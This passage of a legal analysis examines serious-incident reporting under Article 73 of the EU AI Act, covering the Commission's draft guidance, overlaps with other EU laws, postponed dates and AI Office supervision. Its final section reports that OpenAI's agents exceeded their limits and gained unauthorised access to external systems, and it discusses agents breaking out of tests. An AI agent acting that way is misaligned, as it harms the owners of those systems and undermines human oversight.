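The Commission's examples show which incidents would remain reportable. One system cuts power during shortages using a proxy for household income and repeatedly disconnects poor areas (58). Another ranks water pipes for replacement using a variable that correlates with neighbourhood ethnicity, which delays safe water for disadvantaged groups (59). A third uses postcodes to assess borrowers and systematically rejects applicants from mainly minority neighbourhoods (62).

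It is unclear which obligation the system in the power cuts example breaches, because EU equality directives prohibit ethnic discrimination in services but not discrimination by income. In the water example, the provider could argue that the maintenance planner is not high-risk. For infrastructure, Annex III of the AI Act covers only safety components. The European Parliament and Council of the EU's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act, excludes from that category systems used solely for non-safety aspects of "performance optimisation" or "service efficiency". The authority could reply that the planner is a safety component because its failure endangers health.

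The limit on reporting by financial firms probably makes little difference. The AI systems concerned assess creditworthiness or price life and health insurance, so the main harm they do is to people's rights, and firms must still report that harm. Paragraph 61 mistakenly applies the limit to AI systems that "are considered financial entities", but DORA applies to firms, not to their software.

### Infrastructure failures

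In paragraphs 57 and 60, the Commission notes that CER and NIS2 cover the same sectors as point 2 of Annex III, which lists digital infrastructure, road traffic, water, gas, heating and electricity. It infers that providers of AI systems in these sectors need to report only rights infringements.

But two laws can cover the same sector without imposing equivalent reporting duties. Suppose an AI system that controls traffic lights shows green to two crossing roads, and two drivers die. The provider would normally have ten days to report the deaths under Article 73, but under paragraph 57 it would not have to report them. The city might not have to report them under CER either, since a crash at one junction hardly disrupts the road network. The European Commission treats equivalence as an open question in its questionnaire, where it asks whether the duties under CER, NIS2, DORA, the GDPR and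 the Cyber Resilience Act are "always", "sometimes" or "never" equivalent.

Paragraphs 57 and 60 are also hard to reconcile with paragraphs 17 and 18, which treat irreversible disruptions reported under NIS2 as serious incidents. If faulty control software destroys a power substation, paragraphs 17 and 18 suggest that the provider must report the incident, whereas paragraphs 57 and 60 would not require a report.

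One could reconcile the passages by treating paragraphs 17 and 18 as purely definitional. The loss of the substation would then be a serious incident that nobody has to report under Article 73. This reading is logically possible, but it would leave the Commission's detailed guidance on irreversible disruption with very little practical effect. The guidance would matter mainly for Annex I products, such as a safety component in pressure equipment at a gas plant, because Article 73(9) covers only Annex III.

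The wording of Article 73(9) offers a better solution. It makes the exemption depend on whether the provider is subject to an equivalent duty, whereas paragraph 56 of the draft makes it depend on whether the AI system is. CER and NIS2 mostly bind the companies that run the infrastructure, which are usually deployers. A grid operator that developed the control software itself and reported the failure under NIS2, as in paragraph 17, could claim the exemption if the two duties are equivalent. If it bought the software from a company that NIS2 does not cover, as can happen under paragraph 18, that company would still have to report, so the authority would hear from the party best able to explain the fault.

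### Medical devices

The two medical examples of causation in paragraph 13 could mislead a hospital supplier about what it must report. Commercial diagnostic software is normally a medical device, so paragraphs 40 and 65 exempt its provider from reporting the patient's injury under Article 73.

A system that ranks emergency calls would be a better example, if it is not itself a medical device. Annex III lists such systems. If one gave a heart attack low priority and the ambulance arrived too late to save the patient, the provider would have to report the death.

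Paragraph 41 is missing an example, which should show what remains reportable under Article 73 for a medical device. For instance, if software for detecting skin cancer missed far more tumours in patients with dark skin, the manufacturer would report the missed tumours under medical device law. It might also have to report the unequal treatment under Article 73, to an authority the member state has chosen for this purpose. The two reports would concern the same patients and fault but could go to different authorities.

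### Machinery and other products

Paragraph 66 gives machinery, lifts and toys as examples of products to which Article 73 applies in full. This has been wrong for machinery since July 2026, because the European Parliament and Council of the EU moved the Machinery Regulation from Section A of Annex I to Section B, which also lists the laws on vehicles and aviation. Article 73 does not apply to AI systems that are high-risk because of their link to a Section B product. So if an industrial robot's safety system fails and the robot injures a worker, the provider has no duty to report it under the AI Act.

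Machinery law is due to fill the gap. The Commission must add requirements for high-risk AI to the Machinery Regulation that reflect several provisions of the AI Act, including Article 73, and these must apply by 2 August 2028. It is unclear how they will reflect Article 73, because the Commission has to put them in an annex of health and safety requirements. That is an odd place for a duty to notify authorities, and it may not be able to cover infringements of rights. If a robot also monitors workers' performance, a use listed in Annex III of the AI Act, that function could still be high-risk in its own right and subject to Article 73.

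Lifts and toys remain in Section A, and their makers may have to report the same incident twice. The amendment allows the Commission to limit some AI Act requirements where product laws offer equivalent protection, but only those in Articles 9 to 15 and 17 to 25, so the Commission cannot use this power to remove the double reporting.

### Data breaches, cyberattacks and a single entry point

In paragraph 64, the European Commission promises to clarify later how the AI Act's reporting duty overlaps with those in the GDPR and the Cyber Resilience Act. Treating the GDPR duty as equivalent would do little to reduce double reporting. Even where another law imposes an equivalent duty, Article 73(9) still requires rights infringements to be reported, and a large leak of personal data is likely to be one because data protection is a Charter right.

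The Cyber Resilience Act's reporting duties took effect after the Commission published the draft. Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers have had to report actively exploited vulnerabilities and severe security incidents, according to the European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act* page. They must send an early warning within 24 hours and a full notification within 72 hours. The final report is due within a month for a severe incident, or within 14 days of a fix becoming available for a vulnerability. Manufacturers submit these reports once, through a platform run by the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA. Markovic (2026), in *ENISA launched the CRA Single Reporting Platform for actively exploited vulnerabilities*, reported that the platform is now live.

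This law, unlike CER and NIS2, binds the maker of the product, who is often also the provider of the AI system. If hackers exploited a flaw in hiring software installed at hundreds of companies and copied 50,000 CVs, the provider would have to send a warning through the platform within a day. The employers would have to notify their data protection authorities of the breach. If the leak also counted as a serious incident, the provider would have to send the market surveillance authority a separate report on the AI Act form.

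The Commission has proposed a single entry point for incident reports, but it would not cover reports under Article 73. A company could use one notification to meet several legal duties, according to *Digital Omnibus package*, a summary by the law firm Bird & Bird. *EU proposes single entry point for cyber incident reporting*, by the law firm Slaughter and May, lists the laws covered as NIS2, the GDPR, DORA, CER and the EU's regulation on digital identity. *Regulatory Simplification*, by the telecoms company Telefónica, confirms that the proposal does not yet include AI incidents. In *Digital omnibus a first step and what must come next now* (2026), the industry association DIGITALEUROPE asked lawmakers to add the AI Act.

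National governments want a less ambitious system. They agreed their position in the Council in October 2026, according to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* (2026) reports that each member state would have its own entry point for cyber and data incidents, with an information point at EU level. An earlier Council working paper describes the information point as a public website that explains when, where and how to report, and may redirect visitors to national forms. Talks with the European Parliament can begin only once it has agreed its own position.

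## The consultation, the postponement and the draft's status in 2026

The questionnaire that the European Commission published with the draft has 38 questions in five parts. The first 26 concern definitions and procedure. One asks for up to five practical cases, eight cover overlaps with other laws for the uses in Annex III, two do the same for the products in Annex I, and the last is about the template.

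Most questions in the first part ask respondents to tick a box to show whether they agree with the examples in a paragraph. Anyone who disagrees has 500 characters, or about 80 words, to explain why. Suggestions for new examples can often be three times as long. This format is better suited to filling gaps in a list of examples than to testing the rule behind it. For instance, the Commission asks for examples of infringements that do and do not interfere with Charter rights "on a large scale". A respondent who thinks the Act contains no such condition would have to argue this in about 80 words, in reply to a question about examples.

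The Commission promised to publish a summary of the consultation results, using aggregated data and no direct quotations. At the end of May 2026, nearly seven months after the consultation closed, the Commission's consultation page still offered only the draft and the template.

### What respondents asked for

Few organisations have published their responses. Those that have include two industry associations, AFME and BSA, and the AI Accountability Lab, a research group at Trinity College Dublin. None of the three is an association of patients, job applicants or borrowers, so their responses are a poor guide to the full set the Commission received.

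The lab objected to the consultation's "extremely short character limit" and gave this as its reason for writing an expanded version of its answers, *AIAL's comments for Targeted stakeholder consultation on the Commissions Draft Guidance* (Pandit, 2025).

*EU: BSA Calls for Smarter, Streamlined AI Incident Oversight* (2025), from the software industry group BSA, argues that a reporting system that collected every "hiccup" would be costly and worse at finding serious incidents. The draft requires far less than that, because a misclassification is reportable only if it leads to one of the four harms. BSA's argument is stronger for breaches of rights, where the Act sets no threshold. But BSA wants serious infringements to be reported, which is a test of severity rather than scale. Under that test, a provider might well have to report the week-long detention of one misidentified man, which the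 draft's large-scale condition excludes.

The best reply to BSA is that an authority can set aside a trivial report fairly quickly, whereas an unreported fault can keep harming people at every other customer of the same provider. Authorities could also sort the reports by severity if the template had a field for it.

DLA Piper (2025) reports that industry has widely criticised the vague terms in the Act's definition. AFME asks for objective criteria for "large scale", comparable to the 5% threshold for property, and for quantitative criteria for causation. The request on scale is reasonable, since DORA already has thresholds of this kind. The request on causation would be hard to meet, because a provider that has just learned of a biased ranking can rarely quantify the probability that its software caused it.

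AFME's main demand is that firms only have to "report once". It regards the reporting duties under DORA, the GDPR and the Cyber Resilience Act as always equivalent to Article 73. The only incidents it could think of outside all three were breaches of fundamental rights, and it believes the GDPR covers those too, so it wants the exemption for equivalent duties to include these breaches.

This overstates what companies must report under the GDPR. Its reporting duty covers personal data breaches, which are security failures that expose, alter or destroy data. A credit-scoring system can discriminate against a neighbourhood without any such failure. In AFME's own example, which is closer to a breach, faulty data feeds corrupt the records of clients from one area, and the system then repeatedly misjudges their credit risk. Even in that case, the Commission could not grant AFME's request through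 guidance, because guidance cannot override Article 73(9). Lawmakers amended the Act eight months later but did not change that rule.

In another of AFME's examples, a company builds recruitment software on someone else's general-purpose model, and an update to the model introduces a bias against one group. AFME uses the case to show the overlap with employment law. The software company would also have to report and explain a fault in a model it may be unable to inspect.

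AFME asks why deployers get only 24 hours when providers get 15 days. The provider needs longer because it has to establish a likely cause, while the deployer only has to pass on what it has noticed. AFME also suggests that a provider's report should make the deployer's unnecessary. That would save little work, because under the draft's timetable the deployer's notice would normally come first.

AFME's objection to the rule on preserving evidence is stronger. Responding to an incident usually involves updating software or changing configurations, and AFME wants the rule to cover only changes that may "significantly" affect an investigation. The rule only requires firms to give notice of changes, though AFME seems to assume that it forbids repairs. Still, a firm may change dozens of settings in an hour during an outage, and a notice about each would be of little use.

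AFME's proposals would lengthen the template by adding fields for the categories of personal data involved, the legal basis for processing them and whether the system made automated decisions. Companies could also attach logs and dataset versions securely. The most useful proposal is a field for the reference number of any related GDPR report, which would let authorities recognise when two reports describe the same event.

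### The timetable for the guidance

The final guidance was originally expected to apply from 2 August 2026, according to Latham & Watkins' *European Commission Publishes Draft Guidance*. The rules for most high-risk systems were due to start on the same day. But on 19 November 2025, twelve days after the consultation closed, the Commission proposed to postpone those rules. Its proposed regulation, the Digital Omnibus on AI, lists twelve sets of guidance in preparation, including guidance on serious incidents, for which it gives no date.

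The Commission was also late with its guidelines on which systems are high-risk. Providers need these guidelines to determine whether Article 73 covers their systems. They were due by 2 February 2026, and CADE's *EU Commission to delay high risk AI guidance* describes the delay as the second missed deadline. Duball's *European Commission delivers draft high-risk AI guidelines after delays* reports that the Commission released a draft for consultation on 19 May.

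The Commission had proposed to link the start of the high-risk rules to the availability of technical standards and other support. Lawmakers instead set fixed dates of 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and 2 August 2028 for the products in Annex I. The European Parliament and Council justified the delay by citing late standards and member states that had not set up their authorities in time. The amendment entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the original rules would have started to apply.

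The amendment also requires the Commission to publish two other documents: by 1 August 2027, guidelines on the overlap with product laws, and by 2 September 2027, guidance on how providers monitor their systems after sale. It sets no new deadline for the guidance on serious incidents, so the only date in the Act for that guidance is still 2 August 2025. In August 2026, Latvijas Banka's *Draft guidelines for public consultation on artificial intelligence* still listed that guidance as a draft.

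### When Article 73 starts to apply

The postponement does not mention Article 73. Article 113 of the official text (European Union, 2026) postpones only Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III, which contain the classification rules and the main duties of providers and deployers. Article 73 is in Chapter IX, so the Act's general starting date of 2 August 2026 seems to apply. *Beyond Predictable Paths*, a paper on reporting security incidents by Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues (2026), accordingly gives that date for the reporting duty and the later dates for the Chapter III requirements, but Latvia's central bank, Latvijas Banka, gives the later dates for both.

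The wording favours Pustozerova and colleagues' interpretation. Before the amendment, Article 113 postponed the classification of Annex I products together with "the corresponding obligations in this Regulation", which would have included Article 73. The amended article omits that phrase.

However, this makes no practical difference for now. Article 73 binds only providers of high-risk systems, and Article 6, which determines which systems are high-risk, is itself in Section 1 of Chapter III. Until Article 6 applies, no system is legally high-risk, so no provider has obligations under Article 73.

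Latvijas Banka's conclusion is right, and no provider will have to report under Article 73 before 2 December 2027. One could object that the maker of hiring software can already see its product listed in Annex III, but Article 111(2) separately supports the same conclusion. If a high-risk system is on the market before the Chapter III rules start, the Act applies to its provider and deployers only if the design changes significantly from that date onwards. This covers every system on sale in 2026.

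### Systems already on the market

Article 111(2) has no general end date, so it will still matter long after 2027. According to the recitals, whether it applies depends on when the provider sold the first unit of a given type and model. The provider may keep selling units to new customers without additional obligations, as long as the design stays the same.

| System | First on the market | Duty to report under Article 73 |
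|---|---|---|
| Hiring software, design unchanged | October 2027 | None |
| Hiring software, significantly redesigned in May 2029 | October 2027 | From the redesign |
| New hiring software | January 2028 | From the start |
| AI safety component in a lift, design unchanged | January 2028 | None |
| Software that assesses welfare claims for a public authority | October 2027 | By 2 August 2030 at the latest |

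If a biased recruitment system went on sale in October 2027, its provider could therefore learn in 2030 that the system had rejected thousands of applicants because of their ethnicity, and still have no duty to report this. Equality law would still apply, but the authority would have to find out about the rejections some other way.

Much therefore depends on what counts as a significant change in design, which is hard to determine for software that changes constantly. A system that retrains itself every night on recruiters' choices may behave quite differently after a year, although nobody has redesigned it. The Commission's planned guidelines on "substantial modification", a related term elsewhere in the Act, may help. Meanwhile, providers have a reason to launch products before the deadline and then avoid major improvements. Authorities should expect few reports at first, and should not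 treat a low number as evidence that older systems are safe.

### Reports that go to the AI Office

The amendment also changes who receives some of the reports. Under the new Article 75(1a), providers of high-risk systems that the AI Office supervises must report serious incidents to that office and not to national authorities. The deadlines and most other rules in Article 73 still apply. The European Union text gives the AI Office exclusive supervision of two groups of systems:

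- systems built on a general-purpose model, if the same company or corporate group developed both the model and the system;
- systems that are part of a very large online platform or search engine, or that are themselves one.

The first group has several exceptions. National authorities remain responsible for systems related to Annex I products, critical infrastructure and the administration of justice, as well as certain systems from police forces, border authorities and financial institutions.

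A company that develops its own general-purpose model and sells a hiring tool built on it would therefore report to the AI Office. A start-up that sells a nearly identical tool built on a licensed model would report to the national authority. This division makes sense where the fault lies in the model, because the AI Office also supervises the model's developer, but it makes less sense for the start-up's tool, which may have the same fault.

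The new route can also bypass the country where the harm occurred. Suppose an American company has its EU representative in Ireland, and its hiring tool discriminates against applicants in Spain. The report would have gone to the Spanish authority under Article 73(1), but under Article 75(1a) it goes to the AI Office, which must promptly forward the relevant information to the Irish authority.

The Spanish authority may still hear from the employer, since deployers outside the provider's corporate group remain under national supervision. But an employer that has not noticed the bias will not report it. If the Spanish authority has good reasons to suspect a breach, it can ask the AI Office to act, and the office then has up to four months to say whether it will.

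The draft predates all this and refers only to national authorities. The final version will have to explain where a deployer should report when it cannot reach such a provider. Article 75(1a) mentions only providers, but under the draft the deployer would take over the provider's duties, so either answer is defensible.

The penalties also depend on who supervises the provider. The AI Office can fine a provider under its supervision for breaching any applicable provision of the Act, up to the general maximum of €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover. For other providers, that maximum applies to the duties listed in Article 99(4), which do not include the Article 73 duty to report serious incidents. Member states must set their own penalties for failing to report, so these may vary by country.

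### General-purpose models and the OpenAI incident

Article 55 creates a separate duty for providers whose general-purpose models pose systemic risk. They must report serious incidents to the AI Office, and Latvijas Banka notes that they have their own template. This duty has applied since August 2025, and the postponement does not affect it. Pustozerova and colleagues consider the EU's voluntary code of practice for these providers the most detailed EU instrument on incident reporting. According to the code, companies cannot reconstruct everything about an incident afterwards, so they have to collect some of the information in advance.

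Both duties rely on the definition of a serious incident in Article 3(49), which fits general-purpose models poorly. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents exceeded their intended limits and gained unauthorised access to external systems in an incident involving Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. This was an unplanned deviation, so it would meet the draft's test for an incident. But unauthorised access is not one of the four harms in the definition, so the incident would count as serious only if it led to one of them, for example by exposing personal data in breach of EU law. The cost of investigating and repairing the damage would probably not count as harm to property.

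The code of practice fills part of this gap for companies that sign it. It sets a five-day deadline for reporting serious cybersecurity breaches that involve a model, including cyberattacks. But a voluntary code cannot add a fifth harm to Article 3(49), so a company could follow the code and still deny that the law required a report.

Lawyers also disagree about whether the Act covers such events. The Next Web (2026), in *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports*, mentions an argument that the Act's research exemption applies to this kind of testing. If that is correct, Article 55 did not require a report, whatever the harm. The exemption covers research, testing and development before a model or system goes on the market, so the argument is much weaker for a model that customers already use. The exemption also does not cover testing in real-world conditions.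 It is unclear whether a laboratory test becomes a real-world test when an agent breaks out of it, because the Act's definition of real-world testing assumes that the developer meant to test in real-world conditions.

Because both articles use the same definition of "serious incident", the Commission's reading of Article 73 could also affect Article 55. If infringements of rights count under Article 73 only when they are large-scale, the developer of a general-purpose model could argue that the same is true under Article 55. The draft formally applies only to high-risk systems, but nothing in it rules out this argument.
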